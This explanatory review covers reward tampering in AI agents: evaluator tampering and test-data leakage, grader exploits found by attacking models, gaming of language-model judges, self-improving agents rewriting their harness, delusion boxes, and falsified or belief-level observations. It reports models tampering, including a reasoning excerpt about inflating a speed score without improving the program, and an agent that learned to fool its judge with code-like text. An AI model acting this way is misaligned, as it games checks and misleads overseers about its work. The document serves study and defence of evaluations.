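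The simplest defence is to calculate the score with a copy of the evaluation script that the agent can't access. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how well this works on three machine-learning tasks: assessing credit risk, classifying images and detecting sentiment in sentences. Each workspace contained a training script, an evaluation script and the data. The agent could inflate its score by tampering with the evaluator or by using the test data or its labels during training (leakage).

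The study compared four arrangements. A scripted attacker tried both methods in every run to test what each defence could block. Ordinary agents were asked only to improve the score. The results were the same for both language models.

| Arrangement | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Ordinary agents' runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
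| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data closed during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every compromised run by an ordinary agent involved tampering with the evaluator. The logs showed no attempts at leakage, although they might not include files that a separate process had opened.

The zeros for the locked evaluator follow from its design. The agent can still edit the script in its workspace, but the harness ignores that script and reports the score from the clean copy. The experiment adds only the 50 per cent figure, which needs some caution. Atinafu and Cohen used two small open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, and counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. They also ran two kinds of ordinary agent equally often. Both models would show a rate of 50 per cent if one kind always edited the evaluator and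 the other never did. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often language models in general would tamper.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by roughly 25 to 31 per cent for ordinary agents. For a control agent that made no edits, both protections together added about 2 per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the ordinary agents' repeated edits and evaluations, which trigger more of the trusted checks.

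Thaman tested 13 much more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks have several steps, such as cleaning data, training a model and evaluating it on hidden examples, and an agent can complete every task honestly. A grader outside the sandbox checks whether the work is correct. A separate set of rules searches the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with evaluation code or settings, so a run can be both correct and exploitative.

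The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest rate, at 11.8 per cent. The most common kinds of exploit were faking or skipping required steps (31 per cent of exploits) and taking answers from files that the task didn't mention (24 per cent). Tampering was one of the two main kinds for four models, including R1-Zero and o3. In one tampering episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed without having to make the program faster, and described this as the simpler and more reliable way to do the task.

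R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 have the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mainly on examples. V3 exploited the tasks in only 0.6 per cent of runs. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although their later training also differed in other ways.

Thaman then protected the evaluation files, restricted what the agent could read, verified each step and randomised intermediate results. Across all models, the share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2 against 82.8 per cent). Protecting the evaluation had the largest effect of any single measure.

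A low rate on these tasks may not carry over to harder ones. When Thaman made the honest solution take more work and left the available exploits unchanged, the rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance in a single model, and R1-Zero's reached 22.3 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models tamper.

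### Grading in a separate sandbox

Even when the grading script is locked, an agent running on the same machine can interfere by replacing a program or software library that the script relies on. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first measured how common such weaknesses are. They told three leading models, which weren't shown the grader's code, to pass 1,860 benchmark tasks without solving them. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22 per cent. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a well-known benchmark of command-line work, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks.

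Their remedy starts with what they call verifier separation. After the agent finishes, the harness creates a new sandbox with a clean copy of the grader and transfers only the files the task was supposed to produce. A program makes the initial list of these files by running a reference solution and recording which files change.

Next, one language model attacks the separated grader and another repairs it. The attacker can read the grader's code, which makes weaknesses easier to find. When the attacker gets full marks without doing the task, the repairing model changes the grader, the agent's sandbox or the list of files to transfer. Known honest solutions must still pass, and a model that hasn't seen the grader must be able to solve the task from scratch. The attacker then tries again, for up to 15 rounds in the Terminal Bench experiment.

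The table shows the results, as percentages of attempts, when Claude Opus 5 attacked the graders. Claude Opus 5 is a stronger model than those that made the repairs. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, and KernelBench is a collection of tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors.

| Benchmark and stage | Attack without help | Attack with known exploits | Attack with the grader's code | Honest solutions |
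|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, original | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| After separation | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| After repairs | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| KernelBench, original | 93.1 | 67.9 | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| After separation | 3.1 | 3.8 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
| After repairs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.1 | 98.1 |
| SETA, original | 90.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 95.3 |
| After separation | 62.8 | 39.1 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
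| After repairs | 35.1 | 15.9 | 74.2 | 90.3 |

Separation stopped most published exploits but did little against an attacker that could read the grader. Repairs worked better against that attacker, but Opus 5 still succeeded in most attempts on all three benchmarks. Because the model was trying to cheat, these success rates measure the strength of the defences, not how often an agent would attack them unprompted.

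Much remains exploitable because the grader has to accept something from the agent. If the agent's output is a program, the grader has to run it, and the program may interfere with the grader from inside the new sandbox. In one Terminal Bench task, the attacker's code disabled the function that compared results. After the repairing model wrote a replacement, the next attack overwrote the replacement, and later attacks skipped tests or ended the run early. The final grader withstood all three of Opus 5's attempts at this task.

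*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, has a grader designed to prevent tampering. The grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it under a restricted account that can't write to the reward file or read the expected outputs. It also stops all the agent's processes before calculating the reward. Some of the benchmark's tests are altered versions of public ones, so an agent can't pass by memorising the published answers.

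Stricter graders can also reject honest work. When Zeng and colleagues removed the checks on proposed repairs, Opus 5's success rate with the grader's code fell further, from 63.1 to 57.5 per cent, but the share of honest solutions accepted also fell, from 91.2 to 71.2 per cent.

Making a grader read-only doesn't stop an agent from gaming it, so the score may still be misleading. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a read-only grader and data with planted shortcuts. In one task, many test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, so an agent could look up part of the answer. Judging models classified 57.1 per cent of runs as reward hacking. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent.

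### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A self-improving agent's task is to edit its own harness. It proposes a change to its prompts, tools or code, tests the new version and keeps it if it does well. Locking the whole harness would make this impossible. But if each new version can change the code that scores it, the process lacks the protection of current-function optimisation, which would score each new version with the old scoring code.

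Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, give an example in which two lines in a large and otherwise harmless change overwrite the accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. They classify such edits first by the part of the harness that fails. There are five roles:

- Execution runs or configures a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns its outputs into scores or judgements.
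- Selection decides which versions to keep.
- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation passes versions, records or memory to later iterations.

Evaluation corresponds to the reward function, and recording corresponds to the reward signal. Selection and propagation come after the reward, because they determine how the process uses the score. An edit to either step can preserve a bad version even if its score is correct.

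The second part of the classification is the obligation that the edit violates. Each of the seven is a condition that should hold.

| Obligation | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record or output matches what it represents |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the required procedure |
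| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions and the resources they reach stay within permitted limits |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and states keep their required contents |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item names the right source, run and version |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item, such as a test, is present |

Overwriting the stored accuracy is classified as a failure of representational fidelity in recording, while deleting an inconvenient test from the evaluator would be a failure of completeness in evaluation. The classification does not depend on whether the agent intended the edit or benefited from it, so an accidental bug can count as tampering.

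To find out how common such edits are, Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to audit the published records of four self-improving agents and of ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness. They had first tested possible auditors by inserting pairs of edits, one tampering and one harmless, at the same place in real changes. Luna found 74.9 per cent of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

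That 6.3 per cent applies to a single edit, while the published results count iterations, each of which may contain many edits. If an iteration has k harmless edits and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.937ᵏ.

The last column below shows how many harmless edits per iteration would, by this formula, produce the whole result through false alarms alone.

| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits needed |
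|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | about 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | about 20 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | about 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | about 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | about 3 |

False alarms could therefore explain most of the result for AFlow, and perhaps for ScientistOne. They are less likely to explain the results for the other three, unless a typical iteration contains very many separate edits. The calculation probably overstates false alarms, because the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering and ordinary edits may cause fewer. Luna also missed a quarter of the tampering edits in the test. The audit is reasonable evidence that tampering is common in some of these systems, but the exact shares are unreliable.

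In HyperAgents and DGM, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The final best agents averaged 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. This doesn't establish that tampering was why those agents won.

The kinds of tampering also seem to differ between systems. Evaluation accounted for 59 per cent of the findings in HyperAgents, while execution was the largest category in ADAS, at 42 per cent. These breakdowns are less certain than the totals because, in the test, Luna gave the wrong role for nearly half of the tampering edits it found. It both found the edit and named the right role 40.2 per cent of the time.

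### Graders that are language models

Many tasks have no exact answer that a script can check, so developers use a language model as the grader. It can run in a separate sandbox like any other grader, but it still has to read what the agent wrote.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes an agent that learned to fool its grader during reinforcement learning. The paper's environment simulates a phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The grader compares the agent's actions with a list of correct ones, using exact rules for details such as which email the agent answered and a language-model judge for free text. In search tasks, the only action that counts is the final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex text that looked like code and contained no useful answer. The text was too complex for the judge, which marked it correct.

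The researchers added a second check on the style of the message that did not depend on the task, and this stopped the exploit in later experiments. The exploit was another case of gaming. Moving the judge to another machine would not have helped, because the judge still had to assess the text that caused the error.

Combining a language-model judge with exact rules makes the judge's errors less important. On 450 hand-labelled runs, Gaia2's combined grader agreed with the human labels 98 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of the runs it passed were real successes. A language model given the same criteria but working alone agreed 72 per cent of the time, and 53 per cent of the runs it passed were real successes. These runs came from agents that had not trained against the grader, so the figures don't show how accurate either would be under reinforcement learning.

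Good agreement with people on a small sample can also be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time. On the full set of 54 code repositories, agreement fell to 51.9 per cent. An agent scored by such a judge raised its score by adopting the judge's phrasing, without getting better at finding defects.

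A weakness in a judge matters in training only if the agent comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore audits judges before training by measuring how often a judge accepts certain empty answers and how often the model produces them. If the model gives such an answer 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepts it 10 per cent of the time, about 4 answers in 1,000 earn an undeserved reward. In the study's training set-up, that came to about one undeserved reward per step, or 300 over the whole run, roughly the number at which a model had learned to exploit a deliberately flawed judge. For another judge, the expected number was below 0.17 per step, or about 50 in total, and the researchers decided that training a model against that judge was not worthwhile.

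## Feeding the reward function false observations

An agent that can't alter its reward function may still be able to falsify the observations that the function scores. If the agent changes the test inputs, or the image that a camera sends, the reward function calculates correctly but rewards a situation that doesn't exist. Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving.

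Current-function optimisation removes an agent's reason to rewrite its reward function, but it doesn't stop the agent from feeding that function false observations. The car's reward function takes coordinates as input. A plan that uses the bug to produce the right coordinates scores as well under the car's present function as a plan to drive there, and it earns the reward sooner.

### The delusion box

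In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. Their agents are modeled on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI starts with some degree of belief in every program that might be generating its observations and drops those that the observations contradict.

Between the agent and the world, Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box". At each step the world produces an observation eₜ, the box runs a program dₜ on it, and the agent receives the result:

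oₜ = dₜ(eₜ).

The agent supplies the program through its actions, each of which has one part that affects the world in the ordinary way and another that contains code for the box. At first the code passes every observation through unchanged.

The paper compares four agents, which differ in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number contained in each observation | Yes, to set the number to its maximum |
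| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau work out how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let P be that probability, let the maximum reward be 1, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. By programming the box to return 1, the agent can expect more than P per step. By leaving the box alone, it can expect less than

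P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1.

The last term is generous, because it assumes that a world without a box would give the agent the maximum for honest work. Even so, using the box is better whenever

P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time P reaches two-thirds, and one that averages 0.9 will use it by the time P reaches about 91 per cent. Doing well at the real task only delays the switch, since Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be sure enough of the box.

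The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the agent can display a convincing sequence in k steps but needs l steps to reach the goal in the world, it uses the box once P exceeds 2ᵏ⁻ˡ. With k = 3 and l = 10, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

A complex world causes prediction errors, so the prediction-seeking agent uses the box to replace its view of the world with something simple. The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference. The box can only show it the output of a program that the agent itself wrote. Once the agent knows that the box is there, that output can't rule out any more candidate environments, so the agent has to observe the world to learn more.

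Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but they give arguments rather than complete proofs, and their argument about this agent covers an idealised version that already knows its true environment. Bill Hibbard, who proposed the main remedy for the delusion box, writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the agent may prefer the world to the box if it can't predict the world and the box's programs can't generate truly random observations. A box with a random number generator could keep surprising the agent indefinitely.

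Something similar happens in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of this family of agents. In one gridworld, a tile next to the starting position emits random noise. Two knowledge-seeking agents value unpredictable observations, so they stop exploring and watch the noise indefinitely. A third agent values only observations that change its beliefs about the environment. It learns nothing from the noise, so it ignores the tile and explores normally.

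A knowledge-seeking agent that avoided all these traps would still be of limited use to designers who want it to clean floors or drive a car to its destination. Hibbard also points out that it would have the usual instrumental reasons to acquire resources and get around people who obstruct it.

An agent that deludes itself can still be harmful. The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only the reward number and can leave the rest of its observations intact, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they blind themselves. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent's program is one that always sets its observations to zero, the reinforcement-learning agent does best by behaving exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive, because its reward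 is already at the maximum and only a change to its code can lower it. The hypothetical system administrator encrypted its owners' computer for the same reason.

### An intended range for observations

The delusion box gives an agent complete control over what it observes. Most agents have only partial control, and some of it is harmless, since a robot changes its camera image every time it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by reference to a range that the designers intended. They write the observation as

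Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ),

where Sₜ includes the features of the world that matter to the task, and Θᴼₜ stands for the settings that determine how those features show up in the observation. The agent tampers with the input if it influences Θᴼₜ so that it takes a value outside the intended range. In the causal influence diagram, the route runs A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, from the agent's action through the observation settings to the reward.

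The definition refers to task-relevant features because a broader one would miss obvious cases. A camera with a photograph in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it, but the dirt in the image no longer matches the dirt on the floor.

The example is another version of the rocks-and-diamonds world. The agent and the reward function now receive observations of only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. The board also has two special tiles. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the four tiles in view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Like small pictures taped to a camera lens, the fakes hide whatever is behind them and move with the agent. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

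Suppose the agent stands where all four tiles in its view belong to the goal area. The intended reward is the number of real diamonds there.

| Behaviour | Really in the goal area | In the observation | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Adds one fake diamond | Nothing | 1 diamond | 1 | 0 |
| Adds four fake diamonds | Nothing | 4 diamonds | 4 | 0 |
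| Pushes in the diamond and adds four fakes | 1 diamond | 4 diamonds | 4 | 1 |
| Tries to add a fifth fake | Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With four fakes in place, the agent receives a reward of 4 per step whether or not it has moved the real diamond, so it has no further reason to do the task. Setting up the fakes takes several visits to the special tile, so tampering increases the agent's total reward only if enough of the episode remains afterwards.

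In principle, the agent could treat Θᴼ the way a current-function agent treats its reward function, and judge every possible future as if Θᴼ would keep its current value. Everitt and colleagues explain why designers can't easily build this. The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, and a planning algorithm can run it on any input. The relationship between the world and an observation takes the whole state of the world as its input. It is usually very complex and outside the designers' control, so they have no program for it to give the planner. Everitt and Hutter make the related point that observations come earlier in the causal chain than the reward function does, in a part that the agent can't see directly.

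### Reasons to keep the observations accurate

In this gridworld, the agent and the reward function receive the same observations, so once the agent has taped over all four tiles, it can no longer see where it is going. It should therefore memorise the route to the goal area before it starts taping.

When an agent and its reward function share observations, the agent has a mild incentive not to falsify them. In the diagram, an observation affects the reward directly, but it also informs the agent's next action, which affects later rewards. Falsifying observations therefore deprives the agent of accurate information, which matters if it still has a use for that information.

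How much an agent loses by falsifying its observations depends on the task. The agent on the board needs its sight only until it reaches the goal area, where it can stand still and collect a reward of 4 per step. The loss is also a weak deterrent if the agent can falsify just the part of the observation that determines the reward, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent does.

If the reward function has its own source of observations, the deterrent disappears. A cleaning robot that steers with one camera and earns reward through another can show the second camera a picture of a clean floor and still find its way around. An agent that starts with shared observations could do the same by building itself extra sensors. This complicates the advice to move a grader into a separate sandbox. Separation makes the grader's inputs harder to reach, which is often the more important effect,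 but an agent that does reach them loses nothing by corrupting them.

Human feedback can reduce the incentive further. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that controls everything its reward model observes but can't alter the feedback data. A person who sees that nothing useful is happening can report it, and the reward model then learns to give the false observations a low reward. The agent then has to do some useful work or find a new deception. This protection depends on how quickly the reward model learns and how many deceptions are available. It also assumes the agent doesn't interfere with the person or the data.

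### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function that looks at one observation at a time can't tell a taped diamond from a real one. If it also receives a record of everything the agent has observed and done, it has more to go on. In the gridworld, it could notice that the agent walked to the special tile four times just before four diamonds appeared. Such a function is called history-based and has the form

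Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ; Θₜ).

Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward function can always avoid the input tampering problem if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy prescribes one action for each possible history. Because the history contains all of the agent's actions and observations, the function can check whether the agent has followed the policy so far. It gives a reward until the agent first departs from the policy, and none after that. On the board, the function could reward the agent only if it steps up once, walks right to push the diamond into the goal area, and then stops. Walking to the special tile would end the rewards, however many diamonds the agent then saw.

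However, whoever writes this function must already know the policy, and could simply program the agent to follow it without using reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues accept that such a function would be useless in practice. Designers need a function that determines from the history whether the agent has completed the task, by whatever method, and the proof does not help them find one. Finding one is hardest when the agent can alter its observations, because the function must then identify which parts of the history are reliable.

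The condition that a reliable policy exists is weak, but it can fail. If the environment is random or unfamiliar, the agent needs observations that contain at least some information about the task. For example, no policy can reliably find a diamond that never shows up in any observation.

A history-based function also offers no general protection against an agent that replaces it. The original function would have recorded the tampering, but once replaced, it can't withhold the reward. Designers can combine the two remedies by giving a current-function agent a history-based reward function.

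### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard begins with the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen. He cares how they are, and he judges this by his mental model of the house, not by what he currently sees. A film can show him invented events without changing what he thinks is happening in the kitchen.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he gives an artificial agent the same arrangement. It first learns a model q of its environment, and the designers define its utility by what is going on in that model. For a history h of actions and observations, the utility is

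u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over every sequence z of hidden states that the environment may have gone through. Each sequence gets a score, and the formula weights the score by how probable the agent's model makes that sequence, given the history. This is belief-based reward. Actions matter in the calculation because the model learns what they do. An agent that has learned that a certain action takes over its display will not read the display, after taking that action, as evidence about the world.

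One of Hibbard's examples amounts to a guessing game about a hidden switch, which is either on or off. On three steps out of four the switch stays as it was, and on the fourth it takes a random position. At each step the agent predicts the next position and scores 1 if it is right. The agent sees the switch through a display, which it can also take over and make show anything.

If the agent observes without tampering with the display, it is certain to win three bets in four and has an even chance of winning the other, for an average of 0.875. If it takes over the display, it loses track of the switch and can only guess. The table compares this belief-based agent with one whose score depends on the display. Hibbard gives the figures for the belief-based agent, and the other figures follow from the same rules.

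| What determines the score | Average if the agent watches the switch | Average if it takes over the display |
|---|---|---|
| The display | 0.875 | 1 |
| The agent's estimate of the switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent scored by the display can bet "on", make the display show "on" and win every time. For the belief-based agent, tampering with the display only destroys information. Its expected score rises when its estimates become more certain, which requires it to keep observing the world.

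If the environment is deterministic, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict what follows without observing it, so belief-based reward gives it no reason to keep observing. In Hibbard's other example, a 1 per cent chance of a random change at each step gives the agent that reason. Hibbard argues only from these two examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves.

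Connecting the reward to the right part of the model is harder. Designers write the reward function before the agent has learned anything, so they can only describe what to look for. If they want John Smith to be healthy, the learned model must contain matches for both "John Smith" and his health. If a description has no match, or several, the agent fails or must keep learning. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work there, but accepts that these descriptions won't work in every environment.

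Everitt and colleagues state the conditions in terms of a belief state Bₜ, a summary of the history that the agent uses for planning. Bₜ might be a set of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function takes Bₜ as input instead of the observation.

The reward function must interpret the agent's belief state accurately. Otherwise, the agent can gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. In the gridworld, the reward has to depend on the agent's beliefs about real diamonds, but the agent also has beliefs about the pictures on its lens, and its model may not clearly distinguish the two.

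The belief state must also contain information about progress on the task, and it can only contain what the agent's actions and observations reveal. If the agent learns its model by trying to predict future observations, keeping track of a diamond improves the predictions only if some possible future observation would show where the diamond is. The gridworld meets this condition. The agent starts with a clear lens and can always clear it again by trying to add a fifth fake, so predicting well requires keeping track of where the real diamond is.

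Finally, the meaning of the belief state has to stay the same. Suppose one version of the model encodes 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even if the world had not changed. A TI-considering agent, which plans for such changes, therefore has a reason to keep its present model, or to match any change to the model with a change to the reward function. This could conflict with the aims of designers who want to train the model further. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, provided that the reward function is fixed and neither the model nor the beliefs it produces directly affect the world.

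*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short defence of Hibbard's proposal, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This argument holds for gross errors, which would probably show up early. It is less convincing for an agent that predicts and acts competently but whose model represents diamonds in a form that the reward function misreads, because the agent's ordinary behaviour may not reveal the problem.

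History-based reward can capture every task that belief-based reward can, since a belief state never contains more information than the history behind it. Belief-based reward is more convenient because the agent has already interpreted the history. Everitt and colleagues leave open which kind of function is easier to design or train.

### Tampering with the beliefs

If reward depends on what the agent believes, the agent can increase it by corrupting its beliefs. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, describe two ways to do this, using a cleaning agent that gets more reward the tidier it believes its surroundings to be. Closing its eyes won't help, because a sensible agent would still believe the mess is there. But if the agent can inspect and edit the memory that stores its belief, it can write in whichever belief gives the most reward.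 It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as evidence of perfect order.

Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether Bayes' rule, which prescribes exactly how evidence should change a belief, prevents an agent from tampering with its own beliefs. The rule governs how the agent computes its next belief, but an edit to memory bypasses that computation. Real agents can also rarely carry out exact Bayesian updates, so they have to use approximations.

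Everitt and colleagues reply that the agent will have no reason to make the edit if it chooses its actions by what it believes now about the future, rather than by what it will believe then. For example, the rocks-and-diamonds board might have an extra tile that lets the agent rewrite its own beliefs. The agent predicts that pushing the diamond will leave one diamond in the goal area, and that visiting the tile will leave none there but make it believe the area is full of diamonds. It scores each plan by the number of diamonds it predicts will actually be there, so it pushes the diamond.

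This applies the reasoning behind current-function optimisation to beliefs. The causal influence diagram supports the argument in the case of memory tampering. In the diagram, the agent's future memory affects its reward only through its own later actions, so the agent's only possible instrumental goal for that memory is to make it more informative.

The reply depends on what the agent assigns reward to. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent would have a reason to tamper if it predicted its future mental states and assigned the reward to those. A developer could build this design without noticing, since the intended one also bases reward on beliefs.

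The argument also covers only agents that plan with an explicit model. Everitt and colleagues say that the question may be more subtle for model-free agents. If the program computes each reward from the belief in memory at the time, an agent that stumbled on a way to edit that belief would receive a high reward. The learning algorithm would then make the agent more likely to edit the belief again, whatever the agent had predicted.

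Even a planning agent can end up with a false belief that yields high reward. In practice, the part of a system that searches for good plans often finds ones that score highly only because the learned model is wrong about them. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as belief tampering, because one component is exploiting another's errors, and the system as a whole isn't trying to deceive itself. They also expect it to do less damage, since a plan that works only in a faulty model usually leaves the agent ineffective in the real world.

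## Manipulating physical sensors

A robot can feed its reward function false observations without changing any software. It can do this in four ways, which differ in where the robot interferes.

| Manipulation | Hypothetical example | What the reward function receives | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling or altering the sensor | A surveillance system that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras | A black picture with no crime in it | Tampering |
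| Interfering with its connection | A robot plays a recording into the cable between its camera and its computer | An old picture | Tampering |
| Staging the scene in front of it | A factory robot puts up coloured tape in a pattern that its reward function mistakes for finished work | An accurate picture of a scene built to mislead | Tampering |
| Pointing it elsewhere | A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt turns its camera towards clean floor | An accurate picture of the wrong place | Usually only misleading |

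Everitt and Hutter present the surveillance system, the factory robot and the cleaning robot as hypothetical examples. The tape has a real precedent in altered stop signs that researchers designed to fool self-driving cars, but in that case people were attacking the car's vision, and the car wasn't trying to increase its own reward.

There is little evidence from physical robots. The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) use simulated boards, and those in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) use text and code. Neither paper reports a physical robot that manipulated its own sensors, and Everitt and Hutter don't report one either.

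The tape counts as tampering, as does a photograph placed in front of a lens, because the picture no longer shows whether the work is finished. The cleaning robot doesn't change how dirt appears in its pictures, so Everitt and Hutter call the observation misleading rather than corrupted. If the designers had bolted the camera to face the floor and the robot bent the mount, that would be tampering.

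If designers reward a cleaning robot only after it has pointed its camera at every part of the floor, it gains nothing by looking away. But this rule would not stop the robot from covering the dirt with something that looks like clean floor.

### Why secure code does not help

Locking the reward function protects the program that scores the input, but an agent that puts tape over a camera lens changes the light entering it before any code runs.

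Cryptography has the same limit. A camera could sign each picture so that the reward function rejects any picture altered on the way. This would stop the robot that plays a recording into the cable, but a picture of the tape would still carry a valid signature.

A reward function could also treat a black picture as a fault and withhold the reward, but security measures do not help determine which other readings are reliable.

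### A model of corrupted reward

Everitt and colleagues use the hypothetical example of a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They represent such cases with a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, which adds one element to the ordinary kind. Each state s has an intended reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which the paper calls the true reward. A corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

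R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

The function C takes the intended reward, Ṙ, and returns the reward the agent receives, R̂. C returns Ṙ unchanged where the sensor works, but always returns 1 in the shower, where the sensor fails. The agent receives only R̂ and does not know Ṙ or C. The model does not depend on why the two rewards differ, so it also covers software bugs and the boat that went in circles in CoastRunners.

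The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less intended reward an agent collects than the best agent that knows the environment. Averaged over time, regret lies between 0 and 1.

If any reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. Both readings may be correct, but the robot would observe the same rewards if showering were worth 0, baking were worth 1 and the sensor reversed both.

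Every world has a counterpart in which the intended reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function makes the observed reward the same. An agent behaves the same way in both worlds because it observes the same things. Its intended rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

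Designers therefore have to know something about the corruption. The paper assumes that some states may be safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory with sensors that people have checked, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. It doesn't assume that the observed reward is always nearly right, because in the shower the error can be almost as large as the whole reward scale.

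Even with this limit on corruption, an ordinary agent can fail almost completely. If n states aren't known to be safe, and at least two of them may be corrupt, the agent's average regret can be as high as 1 − 1/n. With 25 such states, that is 0.96. This can happen even when the agent can reach and stay in every state, and many states have a high intended reward.

An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the intended reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles in the state that seems best given that evidence. But it can't tell from the rewards it has seen whether that state is corrupt and has the lowest intended reward of all.

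Both agents fail because they can learn a state's reward only while they are in that state. A good state and a corrupted one can give the same high reading, and returning to either produces the same reading. Belief-based reward has the same weakness if all the evidence for a belief comes through the faulty sensor.

### Checking one reading against another

With decoupled feedback, an agent in state s may receive a reading of the reward in another state s′. If the fault is in the robot's senses, the reading's accuracy depends on where the robot is when it receives it, not on which state the reading describes. The robot can therefore learn about the reward in the shower while standing in the kitchen.

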